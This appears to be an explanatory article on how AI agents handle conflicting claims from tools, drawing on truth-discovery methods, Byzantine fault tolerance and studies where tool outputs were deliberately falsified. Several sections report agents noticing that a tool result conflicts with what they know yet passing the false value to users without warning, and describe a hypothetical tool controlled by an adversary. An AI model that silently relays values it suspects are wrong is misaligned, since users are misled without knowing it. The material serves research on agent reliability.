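# Resolving Conflicting Claims from Unreliable Tools: Truth Discovery and Byzantine Fault Tolerance

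## Tools, sources and conflicting claims

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by taking actions, many of them calls to outside tools such as search engines, databases, other language models and services that run code. Tools make mistakes, so an agent that asks several of them the same question will sometimes get conflicting answers. It must then settle on one answer or conclude that the evidence does not support any. Two bodies of theory are relevant to that choice. Truth discovery is a family of statistical methods that estimate the true values and the accuracy of the sources together, using only the sources' claims. Byzantine fault tolerance comes from the design of reliable computers and concerns how many components a system needs when some of them may misbehave in any way. Its name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease,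 1982), which describes generals who must reach a common decision although some of them may be traitors.

The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a standard for connecting language models to outside systems, lists database queries and computations as examples of what tools do. A tool can declare a format for its output, such as requiring a temperature to be a number, and the program that carries messages between the model and the tool should check each result against that format. This check catches results in the wrong format, but an incorrect temperature still passes if it is a number.

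Suppose an agent queries five tools, T1 to T5, to find the year a bridge opened. T1, T2 and T3 return 1932, while T4 and T5 return 1931. A format check would accept both years. A plain majority vote gives 1932, by three to two.

Explaining when that answer deserves belief requires a few terms. A *data item* is one question of fact with a single true value, here the opening year of the bridge. A *source* is whatever a claim comes from: a website, a database, a sensor, a person or a model. A *claim* is the value that one source gives for one data item. The *accuracy* of a source, written A, is the probability that its claim is true. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) calls a data item an object, and calls a claim, together with its object and its source, an observation. It also notes that claims need a common format before they are counted, since 29,029 feet and 8,848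 metres are the same height for Mount Everest.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava prove in *Integrating Conflicting Data* that the value with the most votes is the most likely to be true if the sources are independent and equally accurate, and if each source is equally likely to give any one of the false values. Each source only has to be more likely to give the true value than any particular false one, which means an accuracy above 1/(m + 1) for a data item with m possible false values. For example, if the item is a year and there are nine plausible wrong answers, the accuracy must be above one in ten, so sources that are right one time in five are accurate enough.

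Majority voting works best when sources are equally accurate, and this is the condition that fails most visibly. When Li and colleagues searched for the height of Everest, the most common figure among the top results was 29,035 feet, but the figure they took as true, 29,029 feet, came from Wikipedia. Truth discovery addresses this problem by giving more weight to accurate sources.

### Channels and sources

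A *channel* is a path by which claims reach the agent, usually a tool. Channels are easy to confuse with sources because the agent calls tools and counts their answers. Suppose T1 and T2 are search engines that both return the same page from a local history society's website. The agent then has two reports of 1932 from two channels but only one source. Counting by source gives a two-to-two tie instead of a majority for 1932.

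The second search engine is still useful. If T1 had cut the page short or taken a date from an advertisement beside the text, T2 would probably have revealed the error. But a second tool that reads the same page cannot reveal a mistake on the page itself. If the page is right with probability 0.9 and a search tool reads it correctly with probability 0.95, the agent receives the right year with probability of about 0.86 (ignoring misreadings that happen to give the right year). Adding more tools that read the same page can raise this figure to 0.9 at most.

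Lamport and colleagues describe the same limit in hardware. When several processors take input from one device, such as a radar, a protocol can ensure that they all use the same reading, but that reading may be meaningless. For important inputs, they advise installing several separate devices.

One channel may also carry many sources. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) studied how language models handle conflicting search results. Each query came with 9.2 results on average. An agent that records only "the search tool returned 1932" loses most of what it could have learnt from the results.

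### Kinds of fault

A method that handles one kind of fault well may fail against another. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis et al.) classifies computer system failures by whether the content or the timing is wrong, whether the system signals the failure, and whether all users see the same wrong result. For an agent, it is useful to distinguish four kinds of fault, from mild to severe.

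The mildest failure is silence. T5, a library database, is down for maintenance and does not reply. A receiver can detect a missing message only if it sets a time limit in advance, as Lamport and colleagues point out, and the Model Context Protocol advises clients to set such timeouts. A tool may also report its failure by returning a result with an error flag. In both cases the agent knows that it has lost a claim, and no false one has taken its place. The loss can still matter, since the vote on the bridge would have been a tie if T3 had been silent.

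Tools can also make random errors, which follow no pattern. T4 converts scans of old newspapers into text and sometimes misreads a digit, so 1932 becomes 1931 on one page and 1982 on another. These errors are scattered across the possible false values and seldom match. A second scan often corrects them.

A systematic error recurs for the same reason every time. T3, which runs code, calculates a bridge's opening year by subtracting its age from the current year. A bridge that opened in December 1931 is 94 years old in June 2026, and 2026 minus 94 is 1932. The result is one year too late for every bridge that has not yet reached its anniversary that year. Repeating the call gives the same wrong year, and any other tool that uses this shortcut will be wrong about the same bridges.

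A component with a *Byzantine fault* can behave in any way. Lamport and colleagues write that the traitors "may do anything they wish". Suppose someone who wants agents to answer 1931 controls T4. The tool returns correct years for all the famous bridges anybody might test it on, returns 1931 for this one, gives a different year to a different agent, and matches its answers to T5's. The tool's description of itself doesn't protect against this. The Model Context Protocol requires clients to distrust annotations that describe a tool's behaviour unless they come from a trusted server.

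Avizienis et al. use "Byzantine" more narrowly, for failures that different users see differently. The wider definition suits an agent better, because the agent is often the only user who sees the answer. The wider definition doesn't require malice, so it includes a broken server that returns garbage. Because it covers every possible behaviour, a method that tolerates Byzantine faults also tolerates milder ones. Such a method is resource-intensive, and Lamport and colleagues say the only way to reduce the resources needed is to make assumptions about the type of failure that may occur.

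### Independence

Three matching claims are worth more if the three sources could have gone wrong separately. Two sources are *independent* if, given the true value, the error of one tells nothing about the error of the other. For a true value v and claims x₁ and x₂, this means

P(x₁, x₂ | v) = P(x₁ | v) · P(x₂ | v).

Without the condition "given the true value", hardly any two decent sources would count as independent, because both track the same facts. If one good almanac gives 1932, we should expect the next to give 1932 too, because 1932 is now more likely to be true. The definition allows this correlation but rules out any that remains once the true year is fixed.

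Sources that agree often may still be independent, because their agreement may simply reflect high accuracy. Dong and colleagues calculate how often agreement should occur. If two independent sources each have accuracy A and there are m equally likely false values, both give the true value with probability A² and the same false value with probability (1 − A)²/m. With an accuracy of 0.9 and nine possible false years, the two sources agree on the true year for 81 bridges in 100 and on the same false year for about one bridge in 900. With an accuracy of 0.5, they agree on only 28 bridges in 100. Methods for detecting copiers rely on the fact that independent sources rarely share a false value.

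In an example from the same paper, five sources list the employers of five researchers. The first two sources agree on three researchers and are right about all three, so their agreement gives no reason to suspect copying. The third and fourth agree on all five researchers and are wrong about three of them, because the fourth copied from the third. The fifth also copied, but added an error of its own. Plain voting gets three of the five researchers wrong, and for two of those the vote is three to two, as it is for the bridge.

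Sources can be dependent even when neither copies from the other. Suppose the bridge opened in 1931 but a plaque on it bears the date 1932. Two historians who have never read each other's work visit the bridge, and both write 1932. Given the true year, an error by one makes an error by the other much more likely. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, a later survey under the same main title, define dependence as one source copying from another, which would not cover this pair.

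Errors are *correlated* when they occur together more often than they would if they were independent, whatever the cause. In *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises*, Dietrich considers such errors among people who vote on a question of fact. Because the votes have common causes, they are not independent given the truth alone. Dietrich therefore conditions on the whole decision problem, meaning all the circumstances that affect the voters together. Given both the true year and the plaque, the historians' remaining errors may well be independent. This fixes the mathematics, but it is little help to an agent that does not know about the plaque and believes it has two independent pieces of evidence.

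### Disagreements that are not about one fact

All of this assumes that the tools disagree about a single data item, which is often not the case. Cattan and colleagues collected 458 queries with their search results and had annotators sort them by type of conflict. Two annotators labelled each query separately and then settled their differences, and a third reviewed the result.

| Type | Example query | Fitting response | Queries |
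|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly | 161 |
| Complementary information | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? | Combine the partial answers | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes? | Report the debate neutrally | 115 |
| Outdated information | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? | Prefer the newest value | 62 |
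| Misinformation | When did season 5 of Prison Break come out? | Disregard the false claim | 5 |

If the conflict in the bridge example is a false alarm, the most likely reason is that the answers are complementary. Perhaps the first train crossed in 1931 and the ceremony took place in 1932, in which case the tools have answered two different questions and none of them is wrong. Cattan and colleagues found such a case with the query "When did Toyota first come?". The search snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, and the full articles showed that the dates belonged to different events in the company's history. The annotators distinguished complementary answers from opposed ones by considering whether one person could reasonably accept all of them. An agent that gets answers like these should read further and make its question more specific before it counts votes.

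Outdated values need different handling. Unlike its opening year, the number of lanes on a bridge can change, so an old page may have been right when it was written. Adding a date to the question ("how many lanes in 2026?") gives it a single true value again. Dong and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only static information. Questions of opinion, such as whether the bridge is beautiful, have no true value. Cattan and colleagues also classify disputes among historians as questions of opinion. That is sensible advice for writing an answer, but a bridge has an opening year even if historians disagree about it.

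The remaining type is conflict of fact, which Cattan and colleagues label misinformation and found in only five queries. That count is a poor guide to how common such conflicts are on the web, because the researchers chose the queries from existing collections to cover different kinds of conflict. They would also have classed a falsehood repeated by every search result as "no conflict". The label doesn't imply an intention to deceive. In the Prison Break example, the false release date, 30 May 2017, is the day the season ended, so the error looks like an honest mistake. Sorting conflicts automatically was difficult at the time. The best of the five models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the right type for 65.3% of the queries.

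### Where the two theories came from

Truth discovery grew out of data integration, the work of merging databases and websites whose contents overlap. Dong and colleagues considered facts such as who wrote a book or directed a film, which many websites copy from one another without attribution. A forerunner from medicine, *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), estimated error rates in patient records even when the patient's true response was unavailable. In this tradition, an honest source can be wrong. In Dong and colleagues' work, independent sources give false values through misspellings or mistaken knowledge, and the method has to estimate how often.

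Byzantine fault tolerance grew out of work on redundant computers, in which several processors compute the same result and a majority vote picks the output. For the vote to work, Lamport and colleagues, whose examples included missile defence, assumed that all nonfaulty processors produce the same output from the same input, so any processor that errs counts as faulty. In the bridge example, a careful newspaper with a single misprint would count as faulty, just as a liar would. By this definition, at least two of the five tools are faulty whichever year is right, so a guarantee that holds for at most one fault does not cover the case.

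## What language-model agents do when a tool is wrong

An agent with no explicit rule for conflicts leaves them to the language model, which reads the tool results and writes an answer. When a result is false, the model may notice that something is wrong, but this does not guarantee that it will reject the false value or tell the user about the problem. Suppose T3 returns 1932 for a bridge that the model correctly dates to 1931 when asked without any tool. The model may write in its reasoning that 1932 looks wrong and still answer 1932 without a warning.

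### How often agents adopt a false result

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models by falsifying the results of three tools the models could use: a web search, a sub-agent (a second language model that summarises documents on request) and a code executor. The researchers changed only the part of a true result that mattered for the answer. For a question about the German chancellor, they replaced the correct name in the search results with that of Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. For code, they scaled every number in the output up or down by a factor of at most two, and reversed the signs in half the problems.

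The *adoption rate* is the share of runs in which the agent's answer contained the false content, out of the runs in which the tool delivered it. The *override rate* is the same share, limited to items the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The table gives averages over the 14 models.

| Tool | Task | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
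|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 418 factual questions | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | Summaries of 45 documents | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 300 arithmetic problems | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

All 14 models named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth when they had no tool. Several switched to Albert II after reading the altered search results.

Agents sometimes adopted absurd values too. When the researchers inserted the answer to an unrelated question, so that search results named "11" as the German chancellor, agents still adopted the inserted answer 12.6% of the time. Agents did better when a rough check would expose the error. They adopted 13.0% of false sums but 57.1% of false logarithms, and 14.7% of false outputs with the wrong sign but 56.3% of false outputs with the correct sign.

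The instructions may have raised the figures for code, because they told the models to use the tool to solve the problem. In another version, which put the same false numbers in the user's message, six models adopted 1.8% of them, compared with 40.2% when the code executor returned them. The models had a tool to call only in the code executor version, so the gap does not measure exactly how much they trusted tool output as such.

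Stronger models did somewhat better on search. Yang and colleagues gave 90 of the questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. Adoption ranged from 48.9% to 59.3%, and override from 33.3% to 40.0%. With so few questions, the override rates are imprecise (the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5 is 13.6% to 54.5%), but none of the four models was close to immune.

### How common silent faults are

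These experiments deliberately falsified the tool results, so they cannot show how often real tools return false content. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, based the faults they tested on problems that developers had reported for 1,774 public tool servers using the Model Context Protocol. Explicit errors made up 71.2% of the resulting mix, and late or missing replies 9.7%. The other 19.1% were wrong or malformed content with no error signal. A format check would catch the malformed content, about 4% of all faults, but would miss the remaining 15% or so. The true share of silent faults may be higher, since a user who receives a wrong year in the right format may never report it.

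The researchers injected this mix into 25 tasks, using two sizes of one open model and three agent frameworks. Another language model scored the results, and the average score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, a drop of 60%. The agents still completed more than nine runs in ten, so most of the loss came from poor answers rather than unfinished runs. Because most of the injected faults were visible errors, the drop reflects how badly agents cope with broken tools in general more than how readily they believe false output.

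The larger model kept no greater share of its normal score than the smaller one, although the data cannot rule out a modest difference. Other results on model strength conflict. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, larger models usually adopted fewer false results, but not with every tool. *When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) reports the opposite for a graph neural network, a model that makes predictions about items from the links between them. Agents adopted nearly all of its output, and those built on stronger language models adopted more of it, even where they could have found a better answer themselves.

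### Noticing without rejecting or warning

Models can notice a conflict and still pass on a false number without warning the user. The clearest evidence comes from two Qwen models that expose their full reasoning. Yang and colleagues examined the runs in which these models passed on a false number from the code executor. The smaller model mentioned a conflict in 87.9% of its 355 such runs and wrote down the correct value in 73.0%, but it never warned the user. The larger model mentioned a conflict in 96.0% of its 173 runs and wrote down the correct value in 64.2%, but it warned the user in only 12.

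Some of the "conflicts" were trivial, because the label also covered remarks about rounding and formatting. This problem does not affect the measure of how often models wrote the correct value, though a model can write a value without treating it as correct. In search, the two models wrote the correct value in only 17.6% and 28.5% of the runs in which they adopted a false one, so they may often have had no better answer available. The GPT and Gemini models provide only summaries of their reasoning, and GPT's low rates of mentioning a conflict (at most 14.6%) may be due to omissions in those summaries.

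Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted false content from search or code included a warning. Muse Glimmer-30B wrote two thirds of those warnings, and the rate among the other 13 models was 1.5%.

Agents also carry on when tool results contradict one another. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task is sound and the other contains a single change that makes it wrong to proceed. In one pair, a user wants a briefing based on the approved 2024 draft of a policy. In the altered version, the file's metadata gives the year as 2024 but an official registry gives 2025, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent passes a pair only if it completes the sound task and abstains on the altered one, so acting at random passes at most 25% of pairs.

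On tasks with conflicting evidence, the 17 models passed 28% of pairs on average, the lowest figure for any of the eight kinds of problem. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 40.0%. In most failures, the agent went ahead with the altered task. In 74% of failures where the problem emerged only during the work, the agent had already received the decisive information from a tool, though it may not have recognised what the information meant.

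Cautious language is a poor sign that an agent has rejected misleading evidence. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, counted hedging words in the first step of runs by Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. More hedging was associated with failure, as the model expressed doubt but still followed the misleading evidence.

### When a misleading tool is worse than none

Zhang and colleagues designed their experiment to test whether a false tool result lowers an agent's score compared with no result at all, as well as compared with a true one. They kept the instructions, the available actions and the number of steps the same, and changed only what the tool returned, which was either true evidence, misleading evidence or nothing. The "shuffled" misleading evidence consisted of passages from pages other than the one the agent had asked for.

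| Task | Model | True evidence | No evidence | Shuffled evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| Multi-step questions | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Fact verification | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |

The scores for multi-step questions measure word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores for fact verification are the percentage of labels that were correct. In every row, misleading evidence led to a lower score than no evidence. A small test with a calculator gave the same order. The agent solved 83% of problems with a correct calculator, 52% with no feedback and 14% with a false calculator.

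Shuffled text is an extreme case, and an agent that gives up on a multi-step question scores no better than one that answers falsely. In a milder version, which used passages on the same topic that did not contain the answer, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5, still far below the 22.3 it reached without evidence. When only the first search misled the model and later ones worked normally, its score recovered to 39.1. A single false result therefore did limited damage if the agent kept searching and the next results were true. An agent whose five tools all draw on one mistaken page could not recover this way, because further searches would repeat the error.

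### The case for trusting the tool

Some of this may not be overreliance. A model's memory stops at the date of its training data, and tools exist to supply what it lacks. An agent asked who is chancellor today should believe the search results over its memory, and a high adoption rate may only reflect this sensible policy.

In *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025) asked seven models the same questions twice, once from memory alone and once with tools alone. The two answers conflicted on 14.1% of questions for GPT-4o and on 83.2% for the model with the most conflicts. (The paper gives an average of 49.8%, but its seven rates average 39.9%.) When GPT-4o's answers conflicted, the tool answer was right about half the time and the memory answer about a fifth of the time. But for Qwen-2.5 72B, memory was right more often than the tool, so always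 preferring the same source does not suit every model.

GPT-4o was also poor at judging which answer to keep, with error rates not far below the 50% expected from choosing at random. It chose the tool's answer 41.7% of the time when its memory was right and the tool was wrong, and its own answer 41.9% of the time when the tool was right and its memory was wrong.

The override rate addresses part of the objection because it counts only questions the model answered correctly on its own. Yang and colleagues found a rate of 53.9% for facts that never change, against 56.1% for fast-changing ones. If outdated memories explained the deference, the rate for unchanging facts should be low. Arithmetic does not go out of date either. GPT-5.4-nano solved 93.6% of the arithmetic problems alone, yet adopted the false output on 60.2% of those.

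Even so, the override rate cannot prove that deferring is a bad policy. It counts only cases in which the tool is wrong, and an agent does not know beforehand which cases those are. Some of the models' right answers may also have been guesses. In a further test with four-option questions, the override rate reached 91.9%, but the models' average accuracy without the tool was only 40.3%, so many of the right answers they gave up were probably lucky guesses.

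The no-evidence comparison allows a fuller reckoning. Write S_true, S_none and S_false for the scores with true, absent and misleading evidence, and let p be the share of tasks on which the tool misleads throughout. Using the tool and believing it is better than ignoring it as long as

p < (S_true − S_none) / (S_true − S_false).

The scores for multi-step questions give a limit of 56% for Qwen2.5-7B and 21% for GPT-4o, so deferring was reasonable for both models if the tool was usually right. GPT-4o's limit was much lower because it knew more without the tool and so had more to lose by deferring. The objection holds for a generally reliable tool, but an agent that always defers has no protection when the tool is unreliable.

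### Attempts to reduce overreliance

The cheapest remedy is an extra instruction. Yang and colleagues tested three with six models. The table gives the adoption rates.

| Instruction | Search | Sub-agent | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare the result with prior knowledge | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| If there is a conflict, make a different check | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
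| State any conflict to the user | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

Comparing results with prior knowledge reduced adoption of false results most in search and the sub-agent task, but it also made models less likely to accept true ones. Accuracy with correct search results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%. Making a further check barely reduced accuracy. The experiment may have underestimated the benefit of a further check in search, because it altered the results of follow-up searches too and left the agent no accurate source to consult. In the code task, the executor scaled every number by the same factor, so the agent could easily have exposed the fault by running a program that printed the number 1. Such a test is a *trusted check*, a data item whose true value the agent can establish for itself.

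Labels on search results had little effect. The researchers marked results as coming from Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X, or gave them a reliability rating, and told the models to take the label into account. Adoption fell from 75.4% to 70.3% with a "low" reliability label, and to 71.5% with a rating of 0.10 on a numerical scale. When the models were not told to consider the labels, the labels made no dependable difference.

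Further training brought small or inconsistent gains. Training on examples of successful runs lowered adoption by 6.1 points in one model, the largest reduction from any method, but also lowered that model's accuracy on true results by 7.2 points. In another model, it raised adoption by about 12 points. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses lowered adoption in all three models tested, but by less than five points in each. The training sets were small, with at most 258 example runs and 327 pairs, so larger sets might work better.

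Activation steering changes a model's internal state while it writes. In three open models, a simple classifier could detect from that state, almost without error, whether the tool output the model had just accepted was true or false. The researchers then shifted the state in the direction associated with false outputs. At a mild setting, the rate at which one model accepted false outputs fell from 58% to 45%, and its accuracy when the tool was wrong rose from 23% to 29%. In another model, acceptance fell from 28% to 25%, but accuracy also fell, from 17% to 7%. At the strongest setting, the first model solved only 10% of problems even when the tool was right.

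An agent that rejects a false tool result still has to find the right answer. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that repeated each query and accepted the result only if the replies were consistent. Under heavy corruption, it rejected nearly all the misleading results for Qwen2.5-7B and let none through by mistake, but the final answers improved only a little because the agent had to fall back on its weak memory. The filter made the answers worse for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored just 2.9 on the multi-step questions without evidence. It also would not have caught a systematic error, since the repeated replies would have been consistent.

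### Judgement or an explicit rule

An agent's designer can let the model weigh conflicting claims, or have the model extract the claims and pass them to a fixed procedure such as a weighted vote. None of these studies compared the two approaches when several tools disagreed. In Yang and colleagues' search experiment, for example, one tool conflicted with the model's memory. The evidence for a fixed procedure is therefore considerable but indirect.

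A model's judgement can depend on matters unrelated to the evidence. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) measured how often models abstained when the evidence was neutral but the wording around an earlier answer varied. One model's abstention rate rose by 41.3 points when the user insisted on the answer, and another's fell by 31.9 when the assistant's earlier reply was confident. Part of the rise may come from asking the model to confirm a claim, which invites it to reply that it cannot. A vote over the claims for 1932 and 1931 would give the same result however the user worded the request.

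The experiment with labels gives another reason to have a program count the claims. Telling a model that T3 is unreliable does little to reduce T3's influence, whereas a weighted vote reduces it by a known amount. The program can also add to every answer that three tools gave 1932 and two gave 1931, so the warning about the disagreement no longer depends on the model.

Applying a rule still requires judgement. The model has to extract the claims correctly and recognise when two tools have answered different questions. The designer must also decide whether the agent should query another channel, use its memory or abstain when the rule rejects every claim. The weights also depend on how reliable each tool is. Yang and colleagues chose their reliability labels themselves, but an agent facing five tools with unknown records has to estimate how accurate each one is.

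## Estimating how reliable each source is

An agent usually knows neither the true opening years of the bridges nor the accuracy of its tools. If it knew the years for many bridges, it could measure each tool's accuracy by counting correct answers, and if it knew each tool's accuracy, it could work out which year to believe when the tools disagree. Truth discovery starts with a guess at either the years or the accuracies, uses that guess to estimate the other, and alternates between them until the estimates stop changing.

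This can work because the pattern of agreement among sources depends on their accuracy. Suppose three independent sources answer the same yes-or-no questions. Two sources with accuracies A₁ and A₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree on this share of the questions:

a₁₂ = A₁A₂ + (1 − A₁)(1 − A₂).

This is the same as 2a₁₂ − 1 = (2A₁ − 1)(2A₂ − 1). The other two pairs give two more equations of this form, enough to find all three accuracies without knowing any true answers, provided the sources are right more often than wrong. If the first source agrees with the second on 74% of questions and with the third on 66%, and the second and third agree on 62%, the accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

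Real sources skip some questions and choose among more than two values, so most methods iterate instead of solving equations. The survey by Li and colleagues describes the general procedure, which starts with a weight for each source and, for each data item, picks the value with the most weighted support. It then adjusts the weights according to how often each source gave the picked values, and repeats both steps until the results barely change.

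### Dawid and Skene's method

Dawid and Skene's 1979 method estimates a table of error rates for each source k, where πₖ(j, l) is the probability that the source claims l when the true value is j. The method suits questions that share a fixed set of answers, such as whether a bridge is open or closed to traffic. A tool with old data may report many closed bridges as open but rarely make the opposite mistake, and a single accuracy figure would not show this difference.

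The method uses expectation-maximisation, a general technique for estimating quantities when some of the data (here, the true values) are missing. It has four steps.

1. For each data item i, set the probability Tᵢ(j) that the true value is j to the share of sources that claimed j. If three of five tools call a bridge open, it starts with a probability of 0.6 of being open.
2. Estimate the error rates by treating these probabilities as fractions of a case. T1's claim that the bridge is open counts as 0.6 of a correct answer about an open bridge and 0.4 of an error about a closed one. The rate πₖ(j, l) is the sum of Tᵢ(j) over the items for which source k claimed l, divided by the sum of Tᵢ(j) over all the items it answered. The average of Tᵢ(j) over all items gives p(j), the frequency of the value j.
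3. Recalculate the probability of each value. Multiply p(j) by πₖ(j, l) for every source k, where l is what that source claimed, and scale the results so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Suppose open and closed bridges are equally common. T1 to T3 each report 60% of open bridges as open, and 40% of closed ones. T4 and T5 each report 90% of closed bridges as closed, and 5% of open ones. If T1 to T3 report that a bridge is open and T4 and T5 report that it is closed, step 3 compares 0.6³ × 0.05² = 0.0005 for "open" with 0.4³ × 0.9² = 0.052 for "closed". The probability that the bridge is closed is 0.99, although most of the tools report it as open.

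Each round makes the observed claims at least as probable as before, but the procedure can converge on a solution that isn't the best, so the result depends on the starting point. Estimating the tables also takes a lot of data, because each source has two error rates when there are two possible answers and ninety when there are ten. The simpler one-coin model gives each source a single accuracy and assumes that its errors fall equally often on every false value.

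### TruthFinder

Yin, Han and Yu designed TruthFinder (2007) for websites that contradict one another. Every website starts with the same trustworthiness. The confidence of a value is then the probability that at least one of the sources giving it is right:

1 − (1 − A₁)(1 − A₂)(1 − A₃)…

The new trustworthiness of a source is the average confidence of its values, and TruthFinder alternates between the two calculations.

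If T1 to T3 have an accuracy of 0.6 and T4 and T5 an accuracy of 0.9, the formula gives 1932 a confidence of 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936 and 1931 a confidence of 1 − 0.1² = 0.99. The two years cannot both be almost certain, and Dong and colleagues point out that the calculation ignores the sources that gave other values. TruthFinder uses a dampening factor to lower the confidence and to allow for copying, but it applies the same factor whether or not a particular source has copied.

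TruthFinder also treats similar values as evidence for each other. This makes more sense for share prices, which some sources may round, than for opening years, where a source that gives 1931 is no evidence for 1932.

### A Bayesian vote

Dong and colleagues instead ask how probable all the claims together would be if a given value were true. They assume that the sources are independent and that the m false values are equally likely. If v is the true value, each source that gave v did so with probability A, and each other source gave its particular false value with probability (1 − A)/m. Multiplying these together gives the probability of everything the sources claimed. Dividing by the product of (1 − A)/m over all the sources, which is the same whichever value is true, leaves a factor of mA/(1 − A) for each source that gave v. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each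 source has the weight

w = ln(mA / (1 − A)).

The total weight of a value is C(v), and its probability is e^C(v) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all m + 1 possible values. A source with an accuracy of 1/(m + 1), no better than choosing at random, has a weight of zero. A less accurate source has a negative weight, so its support for a value lowers that value's probability.

In the bridge example, let m be 10 and keep the accuracies of 0.6 and 0.9.

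| Year | Sources | Weight of each | Total weight | e^total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | T1, T2, T3 | ln 15 = 2.71 | 8.12 | 3,375 | 0.294 |
| 1931 | T4, T5 | ln 90 = 4.50 | 9.00 | 8,100 | 0.705 |
| The nine other years | none | – | 0 | 1 each | 0.001 |

The minority answer wins narrowly. If T4 and T5 had an accuracy of 0.85 instead of 0.9, 1932 would be slightly ahead. It would also be ahead if there were 25 plausible wrong years instead of ten, because three independent sources would then be less likely to give the same wrong year.

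When the accuracies are unknown, the method starts with a guess and then sets each source's accuracy to the average probability of its values. Averaging matters because an accuracy of exactly 1 would give a source infinite weight. In the example of the five researchers' employers, where the method also discounts suspected copying, every source started at 0.8. After one round, the source that was right about everyone was at 0.52, and the three sources with copied errors were at 0.53. The correct source rose to 0.79 by the fourth round and 0.97 by the eleventh, when the procedure stopped. By then, the three sources with copied errors had fallen to 0.40, 0.40 and 0.21.

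### How many shared questions the estimates need

All these methods assume that the sources answer many of the same questions, have stable accuracy, do better than chance, and are independent.

In the bridge example, the answer changes when the accuracy of T4 and T5 falls below about 0.853, so the agent needs enough questions to tell an accuracy of 0.9 from one of 0.85. An accuracy A measured on N questions has a standard error of √(A(1 − A)/N). Telling the two apart with about 95% confidence therefore takes about 144 questions if the agent knows all the true answers, and more if it has to estimate them.

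With very few questions, the claims may not show which sources are more reliable. Li and colleagues illustrate truth discovery with three sources that give the birthplaces of six politicians. Sources 1 and 3 claim that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, so a majority vote gives Kenya, while truth discovery is supposed to trust source 2 and give Hawaii. But sources 2 and 3 agree with each other on three politicians, and source 1 agrees with each of them on one. Sources 2 and 3 therefore have identical records of agreement, and a method with no other information about the sources would need more questions to prefer source 2.

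### Stock prices and flight times

Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, tested 15 methods on real websites whose data come from databases behind search forms. They collected 16 facts about each of 1,000 stocks from 55 websites in July 2011, and six facts about each of 1,200 flights from 38 websites in December 2011. They took the correct answers for a sample of 100 flights from the airlines' own websites, and those for 200 of the stocks from a majority vote of five leading financial websites. A stock source's measured accuracy therefore partly reflects how closely it matches those five.

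The websites gave more than one value for 83% of the stock items and 39% of the flight items. One stock website had not updated its data for over a month, and without it the figure for stocks falls to 63%. In a sample of 25 items from each data set, ambiguity about what a value meant accounted for about half of the stock conflicts and a third of the flight conflicts. For example, some websites gave the time a plane left the gate and others the time it took off. Among the stock conflicts, 34% came from out-of-date values and 11% apparently from plain errors. For flights, the figures were 11% and 56%.

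Sources were, on average, 86% accurate for stocks and 80% accurate for flights, with individual flight websites ranging from 43% to 99%. The table gives the percentage of items each method got right on a single day. In the "estimated" columns, the method estimated the sources' accuracies itself. In the "supplied" columns, the researchers gave it accuracies measured against the correct answers.

| Method | How it works | Stocks, estimated | Stocks, supplied | Flights, estimated | Flights, supplied |
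|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | Picks the most common value | 90.8 | – | 86.4 | – |
| Hub | Trust in a source is the sum of its values' votes | 90.7 | 91.3 | 85.7 | 93.9 |
| AvgLog | Hub, with less reward for making many claims | 89.9 | 91.0 | 83.9 | 91.9 |
| Invest | Each source divides its trust among its claims | 76.4 | 92.4 | 75.4 | 94.5 |
| PooledInvest | Invest, with votes rescaled for each item | 85.6 | 92.4 | 92.1 | 94.5 |
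| 2-Estimates | A claim also counts against other values | 90.3 | 91.0 | 75.4 | 87.0 |
| 3-Estimates | 2-Estimates, allowing for difficulty | 90.5 | 91.0 | 70.8 | 87.0 |
| Cosine | Measures how closely a source matches the picked values | 90.0 | 91.0 | 79.1 | 87.0 |
| TruthFinder | As described above | 91.1 | 92.3 | 79.3 | 95.7 |
| AccuPr | Bayesian vote | 89.9 | 91.0 | 86.8 | 91.0 |
| PopAccu | Bayesian vote, with some false values more common | 89.2 | 90.9 | 92.5 | 95.8 |
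| AccuSim | Bayesian vote, with support from similar values | 91.3 | 91.8 | 84.4 | 90.3 |
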